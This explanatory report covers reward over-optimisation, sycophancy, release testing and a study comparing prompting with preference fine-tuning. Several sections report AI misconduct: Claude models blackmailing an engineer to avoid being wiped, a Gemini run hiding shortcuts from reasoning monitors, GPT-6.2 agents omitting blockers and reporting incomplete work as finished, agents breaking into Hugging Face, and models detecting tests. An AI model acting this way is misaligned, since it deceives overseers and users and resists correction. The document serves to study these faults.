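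They tried two methods. One was PPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, as Meta's rejection sampling does, but doesn't then train on it. With both methods, the small reward model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. (β here is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The KL divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly as *n* increases. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly it then gets pulled down. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. The table shows the curve for made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

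| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* using results for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For PPO, the best fit was *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*), which peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. PPO moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* did for a similar gain, so a safe distance measured for one method doesn't apply to the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn this may depend on the settings.

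Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also described how GPT-4-judged win rates changed as models trained with DPO and similar methods moved away from their starting point. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

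### How far better reward models delay it

Larger reward models helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With PPO, α was about the same at every size, while β fell by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in reward model size, so the gold score peaked later and at a higher value. More data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one, whereas a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially better score.

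Their formula also gives a reason to collect fresh labels during training, as Meta did for Llama 2. If a developer splits training into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*. At the distance where a single round would peak, five rounds would give 2.6 times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

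In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much data it takes to delay over-optimisation by adding data alone. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights, varying the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they looked for the highest gold score it could reach by choosing from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests.

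This peak rose in line with √(log *M*), which grows very slowly. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 brings half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. Going from 300,000 to 3 million would add less than a third of the improvement from 600 to 300,000 and cost another $2.7 million at a dollar a label.

The researchers' mathematical model explains the slow growth. In it, each comparison provides information only about the two answers compared, so *M* comparisons can at most help find the best of 2*M* answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 random answers is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only about 4.9. The same reasoning limits how far training can safely go, since ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL divergence by at most about log 10, or 2.3.

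The pattern held for all three sizes of reward model and, less neatly, when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. The diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve. For the smallest reward model, a formula using log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, while a straight line fitted badly. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and like Gao and colleagues, they used no human judges.

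Neither experiment covers the case where the labels reward the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues identify this as a separate source of over-optimisation, but their design excludes it because the gold model is right by definition. GPT-4o's thumbs signal is probably an example of this. If users give more thumbs-ups to flattering answers, even a reward model that predicted their clicks perfectly would teach the assistant to flatter.

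### Tests that missed the problem

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm from malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". A small share of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users.

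Offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, though the company had research projects on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

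The A/B test was a weak safeguard against this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward signal used. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. To detect over-optimisation, a developer needs a measure that was not used in training.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the experts. He has a point, but the experts' warning was vague. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. A test that counted sycophantic answers would have given OpenAI a much clearer reason to stop the release.

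OpenAI said it would make these changes:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- treat faults in personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing by experts;
- let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before release;
- improve its offline and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
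- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Most of these measures add work to every update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 10% to 15% of conversations, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 700 conversations with each version. If a person takes three minutes to judge each one, the comparison takes 70 hours, and it covers only one fault. Using a model as the judge would be cheaper, but the team would have to check that it doesn't also favor flattering replies. Letting staff block a release based on their impressions will also sometimes hold back an update that was fine.

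Combining changes makes testing harder still. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before putting them into one model. Ten adjustments can be combined in 1,023 ways, so a team can't test every combination and has to rely heavily on its tests of the final model. Instructions in a prompt can also interact badly, but trying another combination doesn't require another training run.

### Google's misapplied penalty

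Training can also spoil a measure that developers rely on for testing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning the model writes before answering. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Developers read the reasoning to catch shortcuts, so they need the model to keep mentioning them.

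Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features suggesting a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

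In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Google could tell that the penalty wasn't working because it also examined the solutions. A team that monitored only the reasoning would have seen mentions of shortcuts fall by more than half and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

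## Training Claude on reasons: which fine-tuning carries over to new situations

Training a model against a known fault can improve its score on the test for that fault while changing little else. Anthropic found this when it tried to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in a fictional scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data. Examples that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of Anthropic's wider audits. Conversations in which Claude gave ethical advice improved both, even though they looked nothing like the test.

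Most of the experiments used SFT because it is quicker to repeat than reinforcement learning. The team reports similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same requests, so the lessons are more about what the training data should contain than which algorithm to use.

### The blackmail test

In the test, Claude handles email for an organisation and has a standing goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe it, with the approval of senior managers. Models that fail the test threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, reasoning that they can't pursue their goal once they are gone. Two similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

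Anthropic's shorter summary, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same family, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

Kutasov and colleagues blame Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools such as an email account and so taught the model little about how to act on its own. The team thinks Claude took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI often go. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a sabotage test when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name. Some of the good behaviour seems to have been tied to a character called Claude, which the model could stop playing.

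### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic first tried training on examples of an AI resisting temptation. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios that gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and then played the AI. A second model removed the transcripts in which the AI gave in. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, even though the temptations were much like those in the tests.

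Using Anthropic's reward model to choose the transcripts worked even less well. The team suspects the reward model had the same gap as Claude and was a poor measure of behaviour in these situations.

The team then added a system prompt while Claude wrote its answers. In the most effective version, they told Claude to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They deleted this prompt before training, so the model learned to give such answers without being told to. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the team increased the training data to 85 million tokens.

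The prompt changed the reasons in the answers more than the decisions. In one transcript written without the prompt, an AI that manages boat repairs weighs the harm a rival system might do, then declines to sabotage that system. In a transcript written with the prompt, an AI facing an unfair performance test says it has a duty to be open, and plans to document the problem and object through the proper channels. Both AIs behave well, but only the second explains much about why sabotage would be wrong.

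However, training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic also trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

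According to Anthropic's summary, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on cases like the test, so that model's score is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

### Training on advice

The most efficient training set contained only chats. In each one, a user describes a situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude advises them. These chats differ from the blackmail test, where the AI itself faces the dilemma.

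In one example, a power grid requires staff to approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, so the grid's security architect asks Claude how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to choose a number because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It suggests allowing automatic action where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

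Anthropic made these chats in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into short sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude improve the draft.
5. Generate an answer, with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole chat and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section better.

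Step 6 resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI. The table shows the results for Sonnet 4.

| Training data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, answered with an added system prompt | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
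| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice set matched the best result with 1/28 of the data. The model trained on it also had the best overall misbehaviour score in an older version of Anthropic's audit, ahead of models trained on either the small or the large set of cases like the test.

The advice format achieved little by itself, so it doesn't follow that training data works better the less it resembles the test. Most of the benefit came from step 6, rewriting the answers to fit the constitution. When the team left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, close to Sonnet 4's original rate. Leaving out step 4 raised it only to 2%, which could be chance. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers teach ethical reasoning that the model can apply elsewhere. That fits the results, but they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

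### Documents and stories

The team also trained base models on documents that contained no demonstrations for an assistant to copy. Claude wrote these documents, which included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, as well as stories about AIs that behave well. The models learned to predict this text, as in pretraining, and then had a short round of SFT on ordinary chats.

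Training on over 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from more than 60% to 25%. The best mixture, which put more emphasis on positive stories, lowered it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount in that experiment.

These much higher rates aren't comparable to the 1% from training on advice. The document experiments measured only blackmail and began with base models that had little other training as assistants, which is why their rates started at 65% instead of 22%.

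Even stories unrelated to blackmail helped. In one experiment, the team added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, in which characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in difficult conversations. This reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with documents alone. The team doesn't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

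Documents worked better than chats for teaching models facts about the constitution. The team turned each document into a chat in which a user asked a question and the assistant answered with the document's contents. Models trained on these chats remembered less and made up more than models trained on the documents. This may be because a model picks up most of its knowledge from documents. When an assistant in a training chat states something the model has never seen, the model may learn that assistants make things up.

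Models that recalled the constitution more accurately tended to do better on open questions about values and on the blackmail test. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, which suggests that the models hadn't fully taken on Claude's character in training. Opus 4.5's answers also differ in this way.

To check whether reinforcement learning would erase these gains, the team used it to train four versions of a small Claude model on harmlessness tasks. Three of the versions had already learned from constitution documents, and they stayed ahead of the fourth. In a separate experiment, the team added tool descriptions to harmlessness tasks that didn't require tools, and varied the system prompts. Scores on the honeypots then improved somewhat faster, although the users' requests hadn't changed. More varied training seems to help even when the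 model never uses the added material.

### Paying to find out what changed

Generating the training text is fairly cheap, and easier than finding out whether the training worked. At $15 per million tokens, one draft of the 3-million-token advice set would cost $45, and one draft of 300 million tokens of documents would cost $4,500. Rewriting, discarded drafts and the long instructions in each request would multiply those costs, but they would still be small for a company that trains its own models.

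If a developer trains a model on cases like those in a test, a good score on that test may show only that the model has learned those cases. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. The developer then needs other tests that differ from the training data, and must keep them out of training.

Suppose the headphone shop trains its assistant to refuse refunds after the 30-day limit. A test with 300 new emails about late returns would show whether it had learned that rule, but not whether it still gives in to customers who demand a discount, free delivery or a longer warranty. Testing those would take three more sets of 300 emails. Even if the assistant makes no mistakes in a set, its true failure rate on that kind of request could be as high as 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time has about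 a 5% chance of handling 300 emails without a failure (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). At three minutes per reply, checking all 1,200 would take 60 hours, and the shop would have to repeat this after each round of training.

If the shop cares only about late refunds, it might reasonably skip some of this, because a narrow fix is enough. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one trick for getting around a model's rules. Blackmail was different because Anthropic saw it as a symptom of a broader problem.

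Tests also become less reliable with newer models. The researchers used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 partly because both had finished their original training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Later models may have been trained on descriptions of it, and they may also detect that they are being tested even when the test is new to them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for those models, lists OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested.

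Results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of test can matter. On a honeypot that imitates the conditions in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to zero. A team that looked only at this result would have thought the problem solved, but when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra still received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. These figures don't show whether OpenAI trained on anything like the honeypot.

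Anthropic has not solved the problem of making training carry over to new situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who studies the internals of Claude models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, and Anthropic had been using their methods in every commercial model since Opus 4.5. Both accounts can be true, because training on advice and documents can carry over better than training on cases like the test and still not carry over far enough. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their audits cover a limited set of faults and that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models.

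### What a prompt could have done

Kutasov and colleagues compared training sets with each other and report no test in which Claude simply kept the added system prompt, so their results don't show how much of the 22% a prompt alone would have removed. The wording of the prompt matters, since changing the AI's name changed the result, and a system prompt telling the model to stop at nothing made it misbehave more. Training on good answers given under that prompt reduced misbehaviour further, presumably because the model learned to behave well even under bad instructions.

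That suggests one reason for Anthropic to prefer training over prompting. Businesses that build on Claude write their own system prompts, and some of those will push the model hard towards a goal. Anthropic can't rely on its own instructions being in the prompt, but every customer gets the same trained weights.

### Codex and the unmentioned obstacles

OpenAI used a prompt to reduce a fault that had become more common in its newly trained models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this fault under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially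 reduce the omissions.

Suppose someone asks the agent to update a report with November's sales, but the sales file is missing. The agent fills in October's figures and says the report is finished. Prompts are well suited to fixing faults like this. The agent already has the information it needs to be honest, because it looked for the file and didn't find it, so an instruction to list any problems only has to change what it reports.

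The cause of the omissions is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. If graders in training gave higher scores to reports that sounded complete, training would have rewarded leaving out obstacles. That would be over-optimisation, but this explanation is a guess.

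Even developers that can retrain their models have good reasons to keep patching them with prompts. Some faults show up only in the last tests before release, or afterwards, when another round of training would delay the product and might introduce new faults. OpenAI's emergency prompt for GPT-4o was a similar stopgap. Mowshowitz quotes a launch message for GPT-6.2 in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company has more work to do on making its models nice to work with and will prioritize this in upcoming releases. Until those arrive, instructions are the main way to change how the current models behave.

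Using a prompt instead of training also keeps the test valid. If OpenAI trained the next model on hundreds of missing-file cases, a better score might mean only that the model had learned to mention missing files. With a prompt, OpenAI can run the same test with and without the instructions to see how much of the fault remains in the weights.

But the fix works only in the product that contains the instructions. A company that uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its own software would need to write and maintain its own version.

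Prompt instructions can also be used to produce training data. Anthropic's added system prompt was only a few sentences long, and Claude learned to follow much of it even with the prompt removed. OpenAI could do the same by collecting honest reports that its models write under the Codex instructions, then training the next model on those reports without the instructions. If Anthropic's results are a guide, the model would learn more from reports that explain why the user needs to know about an obstacle than from reports that merely mention it.

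## PRISM-X: 530 people compare prompting with preference fine-tuning

In 2022, OpenAI's labellers compared InstructGPT with a prompted base model. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) updated this test by starting with an assistant that had already had preference fine-tuning. They compared two further fine-tuned versions of it with a version given a prompt that described the user. The 530 participants talked to the models without knowing which was which. They preferred both fine-tuned models to the unmodified assistant and liked the prompted one least.

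### The ratings and the four models

The training data came from an earlier project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote messages to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They gave 68,371 ratings in 8,011 conversations, filled in a survey about themselves, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. The researchers paid them £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £15,750 in all. That is 23p per rating, much less than Lambert's price of $1 or more for a preference label, partly because these people had no training or guidelines.

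About a third of them returned in September 2025 for PRISM-X. They were born in 52 countries, though nearly half live in the UK or the US. Each of them talked to four models:

- **Unmodified:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned on preferences.
- **Pooled:** the same model after DPO on everybody's PRISM ratings.
- **Individual:** the same model after a form of DPO that also learns something about each person.
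- **Prompted:** a Llama model with no extra training and a description of the participant in its system prompt.

Each participant was randomly assigned one of four versions of the prompted model, which combined two model sizes (8 billion or 70 billion weights) with two kinds of description of the participant. The shorter description listed demographic facts, such as age, education and employment. The fuller one added the participant's own statement about how an AI should behave and a summary GPT-4o wrote from their 2023 conversations and ratings.

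The individual model used a method called P-DPO, from Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. It puts ten "soft tokens" in front of each request. A language model turns every ordinary token into a list of numbers before processing it, and a soft token is a list of that kind with no text behind it. Training sets the numbers directly. In PRISM-X, all the participants shared ten sets of soft tokens, *V*<sub>1</sub> to *V*<sub>10</sub>, and participant *i* got a personal mixture of them:

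*e*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*<sub>*i*,1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*i*,10</sub>*V*<sub>10</sub>.

Everything the model learned about one person therefore had to fit into ten numbers, *w*<sub>*i*,1</sub> to *w*<sub>*i*,10</sub>. Half of the training loss was the DPO loss with the person's own soft tokens, and the other half was the same loss with a generic set, which the model can use for people who were not in the training data.

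Both trained models were fine-tuned using LoRA with a rank of 8, in one pass through the data. Kirk and colleagues don't give the computing cost, but it must have been small. If each of the 27,172 messages in PRISM supplied one pair, training at the rate for Olmo 3's smaller Instruct model would have taken about 24 GPU-hours and cost about $50.

### What people preferred

Each participant held four rounds of conversation. Three repeated topics from the 2023 study: anything the participant wanted to talk about, something that reflected their values, and something controversial. The fourth, on emotional wellbeing, tested whether the training carried over to a new topic.

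In each round, the participant wrote an opening message, saw all four answers side by side and picked the best. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They also made hypothetical bids of up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. The table compares each model with the unmodified one, except in the first row.

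| Measure | Pooled | Individual | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer chosen as best (unmodified: 22.0%) | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being chosen on the first answer | × 1.31 | × 1.46 | × 0.80 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | × 1.60 | × 1.70 | × 0.80 |
| Rating out of 100 | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| Weekly subscription bid | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

According to a statistical model fitted to the full rankings, the pooled model beat the prompted one in 64% of head-to-head comparisons, and the individual model beat it in 65%. Even the unmodified model beat it in 57%, so describing the user made the assistant worse. The fine-tuned models' lead was about the same on emotional wellbeing as on the other topics.

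### How little individual adaptation added

The individual model did only slightly better than the pooled one. On first answers, its advantage corresponds to winning 53% of head-to-head choices (a log-odds difference of 0.113). After adjustment for multiple comparisons, *p* was .054, just above the usual threshold of .05. The unadjusted 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 56%, which is compatible with a small benefit from individual adaptation but makes a large one unlikely. After the full conversation, the win rate was 51%, and the difference in first places could easily have been chance (*p* = .31).

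Ratings did differ significantly, by 1.5 points out of 100, but some of that gap may come from technical faults. A model failed to answer at least once in 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled model failed most often. Kirk and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the gap shrank to 0.7 points when they instead dropped every round that contained a failure, and to 0.4 when they dropped every participant who had seen one.

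The gain was probably small partly because PRISM has little data on each person. *Drift* (2025), another study of personalisation, notes that each participant supplied at most 50 examples, too few to build a dependable personal reward model. Gao and colleagues needed about 2,000 comparisons before their reward models did much better than chance. The ratings are also noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same answer to the same message twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. It looked only for large disagreements, so these cases don't show how common inconsistent ratings are.

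The pooled model also had some personal information, since its training data included the participants' own ratings. If someone asked about the same subjects in 2025 as in 2023, the model had already learned from their reactions to similar answers. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences.

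### Why the prompted model lost

The prompted model got a profile of one person, while the fine-tuned models learned from thousands of ratings by people all over the world. The pooled model still won easily without a profile of the person it was talking to, so it must have learned mostly things that are useful with nearly everyone and that a profile of one user can't supply.

A fairer comparison would have used a prompt that summarized everyone's ratings. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to extract written principles from preference data, and tests it on two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. The principles for one group strongly favored concise answers, while those for the other often favored more detail. Kirk and colleagues didn't test such a prompt. They also didn't test the pooled model with a profile added, which would have shown whether the two methods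 work better together.

Much of the difference also came from the length of the answers. Every system prompt asked for around 50 words. First answers averaged 262 characters (about 44 words) from the prompted model, 306 (about 51 words) from the unmodified one and 355 (about 59 words) from the fine-tuned ones, assuming six characters a word including the space. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. The next table shows the same comparisons with the unmodified model after adjusting for length.

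| Measure, adjusted for length | Pooled | Individual | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being chosen on the first answer | × 1.02 | × 1.14 | × 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | × 1.19 | × 1.19 | × 1.00 |
| Rating out of 100 | +2.5 | +3.3 | −2.0 |

On first answers, the pooled model's advantage almost disappears. Kirk and colleagues note that the individual model keeps some of its lead, which they take as a sign that adapting to individuals has benefits beyond longer answers. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval for the 1.14 starts at 1.00, and the two fine-tuned models rank equally.

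The adjustment for length may remove too much, because the extra content can make a longer answer better. The figures for whole conversations are even harder to interpret, since people may talk longer with a model they like. But if users want 59 words instead of 44, a developer can try changing the word count in the prompt before paying for training. Nobody tried this in PRISM-X, so it isn't clear how much of the gap it would have closed.

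### The 38-fold difference in tokens

Kirk and colleagues report that the prompted model used 38 times as many tokens as the individual model when people talked to it. The prompted model's demographic description averaged 175 tokens, and its fuller description averaged 581. The average of the two is 378 tokens, compared with the individual model's ten soft tokens.

This ratio covers only the personal part of each request. The model also processes its standing instructions and the conversation so far. If those come to 500 tokens, the prompted model reads 878 tokens and the individual model 510, which is 1.7 times as many. At 10 cents per million tokens, the extra 368 tokens would add $37 per million requests. The PRISM ratings cost roughly $20,000 in pay alone, so it would take more than 500 million requests to recover that amount through token savings.

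A developer who uses soft tokens also has to host the model or find a provider that accepts them, because nobody can type them into a prompt. The pooled model avoids this problem because it uses no personal tokens, and it performed almost as well.

### Sycophancy and relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the models' side of each conversation on scales from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend, for instance by claiming to have had the same experiences. The fine-tuned models also gave more specific answers (+0.46) and were slightly less willing to take a position (−0.11).

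People rated answers higher when they had more of the first three traits. With answer length held constant, an extra point of specificity went with 4.9 more rating points, a point of sycophancy with 2.3 and a point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying each figure by the size of the change in that trait roughly breaks down the fine-tuned models' average lead of 6.9 points over the other two. Specificity accounts for about 2.2 points, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These are correlations, so the true shares could differ, but they suggest that about a quarter of the lead came from sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which many developers would rather not encourage. The ratings used for training came from paid study participants who had time to read each answer, yet the result resembles the change that OpenAI thinks thumbs-up feedback helped cause in GPT-4o.

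### What an 8B model can show about stronger ones

The prompted model's results varied with its size, and in an unexpected direction. The table gives estimated average ratings for its four versions.

| Description of the user | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 57.4 | 51.4 |
| Fuller profile | 58.4 | 52.3 |

The larger model scored about six points lower, while the extra information in the fuller profile made almost no difference. PRISM-X also gives averages in a footnote, 52 for demographics and 59 for the fuller profile, which are hard to reconcile with these estimates. A 70-billion-weight model should be better at using a profile, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain the lower score. Perhaps it kept more strictly to the word limit. The experiment had no 70-billion-weight model without a profile, so it can't separate the effect of the profile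 from that of the model.

Kirk and colleagues warn that they used small open models and did not try to optimise their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models. Other results support that expectation. In *StateWise*, the same 8-billion-weight Llama got worse when a system prompt gave it an extra task, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues greatly changed the behaviour of much stronger models with a few instructions.

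Fine-tuning might also improve a stronger model less. The PRISM answers came from 2023 models, some much larger than the one Kirk and colleagues trained, so that model had better answers than its own to learn from. Most of those answers would be worse than a leading 2026 model's own. Such a model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers, as Olmo 3 did, but nobody has tested this with PRISM.

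Individual adaptation may have more to offer than PRISM-X suggests. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions and estimates the weights from ten responses. People preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time. In the comparable PRISM-X test, they preferred the individual model to the unmodified one 59% of the time. Neither figure isolates the effect of personalization, because a change that pleases everyone would also raise the win rate. PRISM-X could separate personal from general improvement only because it included a pooled model.

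The findings about the judges are more likely to apply to stronger models. People's preference for longer, more agreeable answers doesn't depend on the size of the model that writes them, and training on their ratings rewards any model for giving such answers.

### Simulated users

Recruiting people takes time, so many researchers instead test personalised models on simulated users, where a language model plays a person based on a description. Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment this way, with GPT-4o playing each participant. In one version, GPT-4o read the real conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

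Both versions of the simulation came close to the real overall results. The correlation with people's preferences was 0.99 for simulated users who read real conversations and 0.98 for those who held their own. However, a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models. The first version also ranked the pooled model above the individual one. The simulations did much worse at matching individual people.

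| Measure (25% by chance) | Real people | Simulated, reading real conversations | Simulated, holding their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the participant's favourite | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the first-listed model best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last-listed model best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Participants' ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so that is a realistic ceiling. Simulated users who held their own conversations were six times as likely to favour the first model in the list as the last. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order for each round, so this bias did not distort the overall results. A developer who always listed the new model first would have seen it win regardless of quality.

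The simulated users also wrote polished messages and often praised the assistant, which real people hardly ever did. They favoured safe subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. This changed how the models behaved. With real people, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to draw a more sycophantic reply, so the two escalated together. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic as the user became more so. A test on simulated users could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up over a conversation.

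P-DPO had done better in an earlier test with simulated users. When Li and colleagues tested it on PRISM, GPT-4o stood in for the users and chose the version with ten shared sets of soft tokens over ordinary DPO 62% of the time. Real people in PRISM-X preferred the individual model to the pooled one 51% of the time. The tests differed in other ways too, since the earlier one used only 76 examples, counted ties as wins for both sides, and gave the ordinary DPO model a written description of the user. Even so, a company that relied on the simulation would have expected a much larger benefit than real users reported.

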